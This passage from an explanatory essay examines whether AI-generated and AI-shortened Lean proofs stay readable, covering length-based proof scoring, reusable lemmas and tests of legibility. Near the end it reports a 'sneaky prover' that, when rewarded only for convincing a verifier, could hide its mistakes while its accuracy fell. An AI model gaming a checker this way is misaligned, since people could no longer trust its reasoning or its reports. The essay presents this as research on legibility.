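where L₀ and L are the lengths before and after rewriting, H₀ and H measure the work Lean does to check the proof, and c is the number of k other Lean versions that accept it. An unchanged proof that works in every version scores 33.3, because it gets full marks for compatibility and none for savings.

In their system, one of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 models proposes changes and Lean measures the result, typically in about six seconds. The system keeps a new version only if the total score goes up. Over the competition it tried 13,429 versions, of which 55% were valid. The final proofs scored 87.9 on average. They were 80% shorter, took 83% less work to check, and passed every compatibility test.

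Proofs shrank the most when the model found a different argument. A program that only made small local edits raised the average score on a practice set from 33.3 to 43.7, while the full system reached about 92. One theorem was about a collection of subsets of a finite set in which every two subsets overlap and no other subset overlaps them all. Such a collection contains exactly half of all the subsets. The original proof took 1,754 tokens. The model's proof took only 27, because it used a theorem already in Mathlib that gives the result almost immediately.

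This rewrite probably helps readers, because they learn from it that the result is already known in a more general form. But they still have to read Mathlib's proof to see why the result is true.

People who write Lean also don't seem to have aimed mainly for brevity. Ten of the competition's proofs came from CSLib, the human-written computer science library, and the system shortened these by 71% on average. They were unusually long, at about 400 tokens each, so typical CSLib proofs might not shrink as much.

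### Short code that is hard to read

Gu and colleagues give a simple example of what a length score rewards. Suppose that

- 3a + b + c = −3
- a + 3b + c = 9
- a + b + 3c = 19

and we want to prove that abc = −56. An AI system's original Lean proof took 214 tokens. It showed that b = a + 6 and c = a + 11, used these to get a = −4, b = 2 and c = 7, and then multiplied. ProofOptimizer reduced it to 11 tokens:

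```lean
have : a = -4 := by linarith
subst_vars
nlinarith
```

The first line uses `linarith`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, to show that a is −4. The next line substitutes that value into the equations and finishes the proof with `nlinarith`, a related tactic that can also handle products. The code doesn't give the values of b and c, which are 2 and 7, or show how anyone could find a.

An expert might still prefer the short version, since it cuts a lot of padding and makes clear that the problem is routine. But a student would learn more from a proof that neither version contains. Adding the three equations gives 5(a + b + c) = 25, so a + b + c = 5. Subtracting this from each equation gives 2a = −8, 2b = 4 and 2c = 14. This proof is short and shows where the numbers come from, but in Lean it would probably take more than 11 tokens, so it would score worse on length than the short version.

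One way to deal with this problem is to write a separate, longer edition for readers, as was done for the shortened Riemann proof. In many cases, though, clarity might add very little length. Rao and colleagues found that repeated runs of their system produced quite different proofs with scores within about a point of each other. A developer could generate several such proofs and pick the clearest, if there were a good way to measure clarity.

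### Lemmas that help other proofs

Scoring proofs one at a time also gives a model little reason to write reusable lemmas. If five theorems each need the same argument once, a shared lemma makes the whole set shorter, but stating the argument as a lemma inside a single proof doesn't make that proof shorter. In Rao's system, the model can't add a shared lemma even if it finds one, because it may edit only the current theorem's proof.

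Some projects aim at reuse. Gu and colleagues mention REFACTOR, which learns to extract theorems from existing proofs, and LEGO-Prover, which proves theorems with a growing library of lemmas. They also cite a 2024 paper by Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, *Library Learning Doesn't*, whose subtitle refers to a "single-use" library. Two of the AI-generated Lean libraries that Asher and Pellegrino studied also consist largely of single-use code.

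Aryal points out that people who build provers already use measures such as proof size and the number of redundant steps as training targets. Realized compression could be another, but it counts only exact repetition within a proof, so it wouldn't reward a model for finding a more general lemma. A better target would be the total length of a varied set of proofs, including proofs of theorems the model hadn't seen when it chose its lemmas. This would make it harder for a model to score well with lemmas that fit only one proof.

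### What a better score would measure

Instead of measuring the text, developers could measure what readers can do after reading it.

| What readers do | Possible test | How a text could pass without being clear |
|---|---|---|
| Check the proof | Decide whether it is correct, when some copies contain planted errors | Each step is easy to check, but the main idea is missing. |
| Explain the proof | Describe the plan and say why each lemma is there | It includes a summary that readers can repeat without understanding it. |
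| Reuse the proof | Prove a related theorem with its help | It happens to contain the answer to the related problem. |

In the example with three equations, a test of reuse could ask readers to solve a version with four unknowns, each multiplied by 3 in one equation and by 1 in the others. Readers who had seen the trick of adding the equations would know to use it again, while readers of the 11-token proof would mostly have learned which tactics to try.

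Kirchner and colleagues measured only how well readers could check proofs, and they say that this doesn't capture everything people want from legibility. Their sneaky prover shows why a test of checking needs planted errors. If developers only asked readers how convincing a proof was, a model could improve its score by hiding its mistakes. When the team rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20% in each round.

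In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested something closer to reuse, with weak models as the readers. They showed a weak model the beginning of a stronger model's written reasoning and checked whether it could finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer excerpts and averaged the weak model's accuracy. Reasoning that just stated the answer would do well on this test, so they also tried excerpts that left the answer out, and the rankings were similar.

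The study used 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to be somewhat less helpful to weak models (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B ranked first in accuracy but 11th in helpfulness, though Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in helpfulness. Short reasoning wasn't reliably helpful either. Magistral-Small tied for the second-shortest reasoning and ranked last in helpfulness. These results are evidence against the idea that more capable models produce reasoning that is easier to follow, and against using length to measure clarity.

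However, Roytburg and colleagues studied models reading other models' rough work, and people reading finished proofs may need different things. Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions that were easier for a small model to check were also easier for people to check, but only for grade-school problems. Someone would have to test whether a weak model's success at checking research proofs predicts an expert's. If it does, developers could use the weak model as the checker during training and experts, whose time is scarce, only for occasional checks.

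### A new ability or a different reward?

Most of these results suggest that the models could already write clearly but needed training or scoring that favored it. Kirchner's model was easy to follow before training on correctness, and the game only brought it back to about that level. DeepSeek's model could already write in one language. Rao and colleagues shortened proofs with a model that had no extra training for the task, by giving it an exact score and enough money for about 220 attempts per proof.

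Training can still make a model better at shortening proofs. With one attempt at each miniF2F proof, Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro cut the length by 24% on average, while the version of ProofOptimizer trained with reinforcement learning cut it by 64%. But a general model's later success suggests that this advantage may not last.

Kim and Lee's result suggests that accuracy fell in Kirchner's experiment because it is hard to find an answer and explain it in the same text. Mathematicians, similarly, find a proof before they write the paper. This explanation is simpler than the idea that clarity and problem-solving are separate abilities that compete with each other.

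The same may not be true of research proofs. To explain one well, an author has to know which step experts will find surprising and which ones they can fill in themselves. Grade-school problems barely test this knowledge, and Lean doesn't test it at all. If models already have it, rewarding them for readers' success should improve their explanations quickly. If this training helps only after a lot of feedback from experts, clear mathematical writing would look more like a separate skill.

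### Explaining formal proofs on request

Perhaps it doesn't matter whether formal proofs are readable. Lean's chief architect, de Moura, argues in *Lean* (2026), slides for an April talk, that "AI can explain formal proofs in natural language". On this view, a Lean proof is a precise record that readers can explore with software, and they can ask an AI system about any part they don't understand. Few programmers read the machine code that their computers run, and mathematicians might treat Lean code the same way.

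De Moura gives two examples from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Claude Code proved the formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers and explained the proof. It also proved that there are infinitely many primes, working out the necessary definitions itself, and described how the proof follows Euclid's. His slides include no test of what readers learned. Both theorems are in many textbooks, so a model could explain them well without being able to explain an unfamiliar formal proof.

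Another of de Moura's examples shows that working with formal code doesn't guarantee understanding. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a difficult proof he still had small doubts about. The team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, though Scholze said Lean had helped find a way through the argument.

The Riemann proof was a much harder test. Rubinstein and Liu both had AI help, but Rubinstein's early guide was incomplete, and Liu wrote a full argument only after other people had rewritten the code. AI could help explain even this proof, but asking it for an explanation was not enough.

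An explanation may also not match the code. Lean doesn't check prose. Kim and Lee test faithfulness by checking that the translator keeps the solver's final answer, but that doesn't help here because every explanation of a proof ends with the same theorem, even if it skips the hard part or describes a different argument. A different argument may be fine, as long as it is correct and clear. To test how well AI explains formal proofs, researchers could have a model explain the Lean proofs of recent theorems with no published explanation, and plant errors in some of the explanations. They could then see whether mathematicians find the errors and can use the ideas to prove something else.
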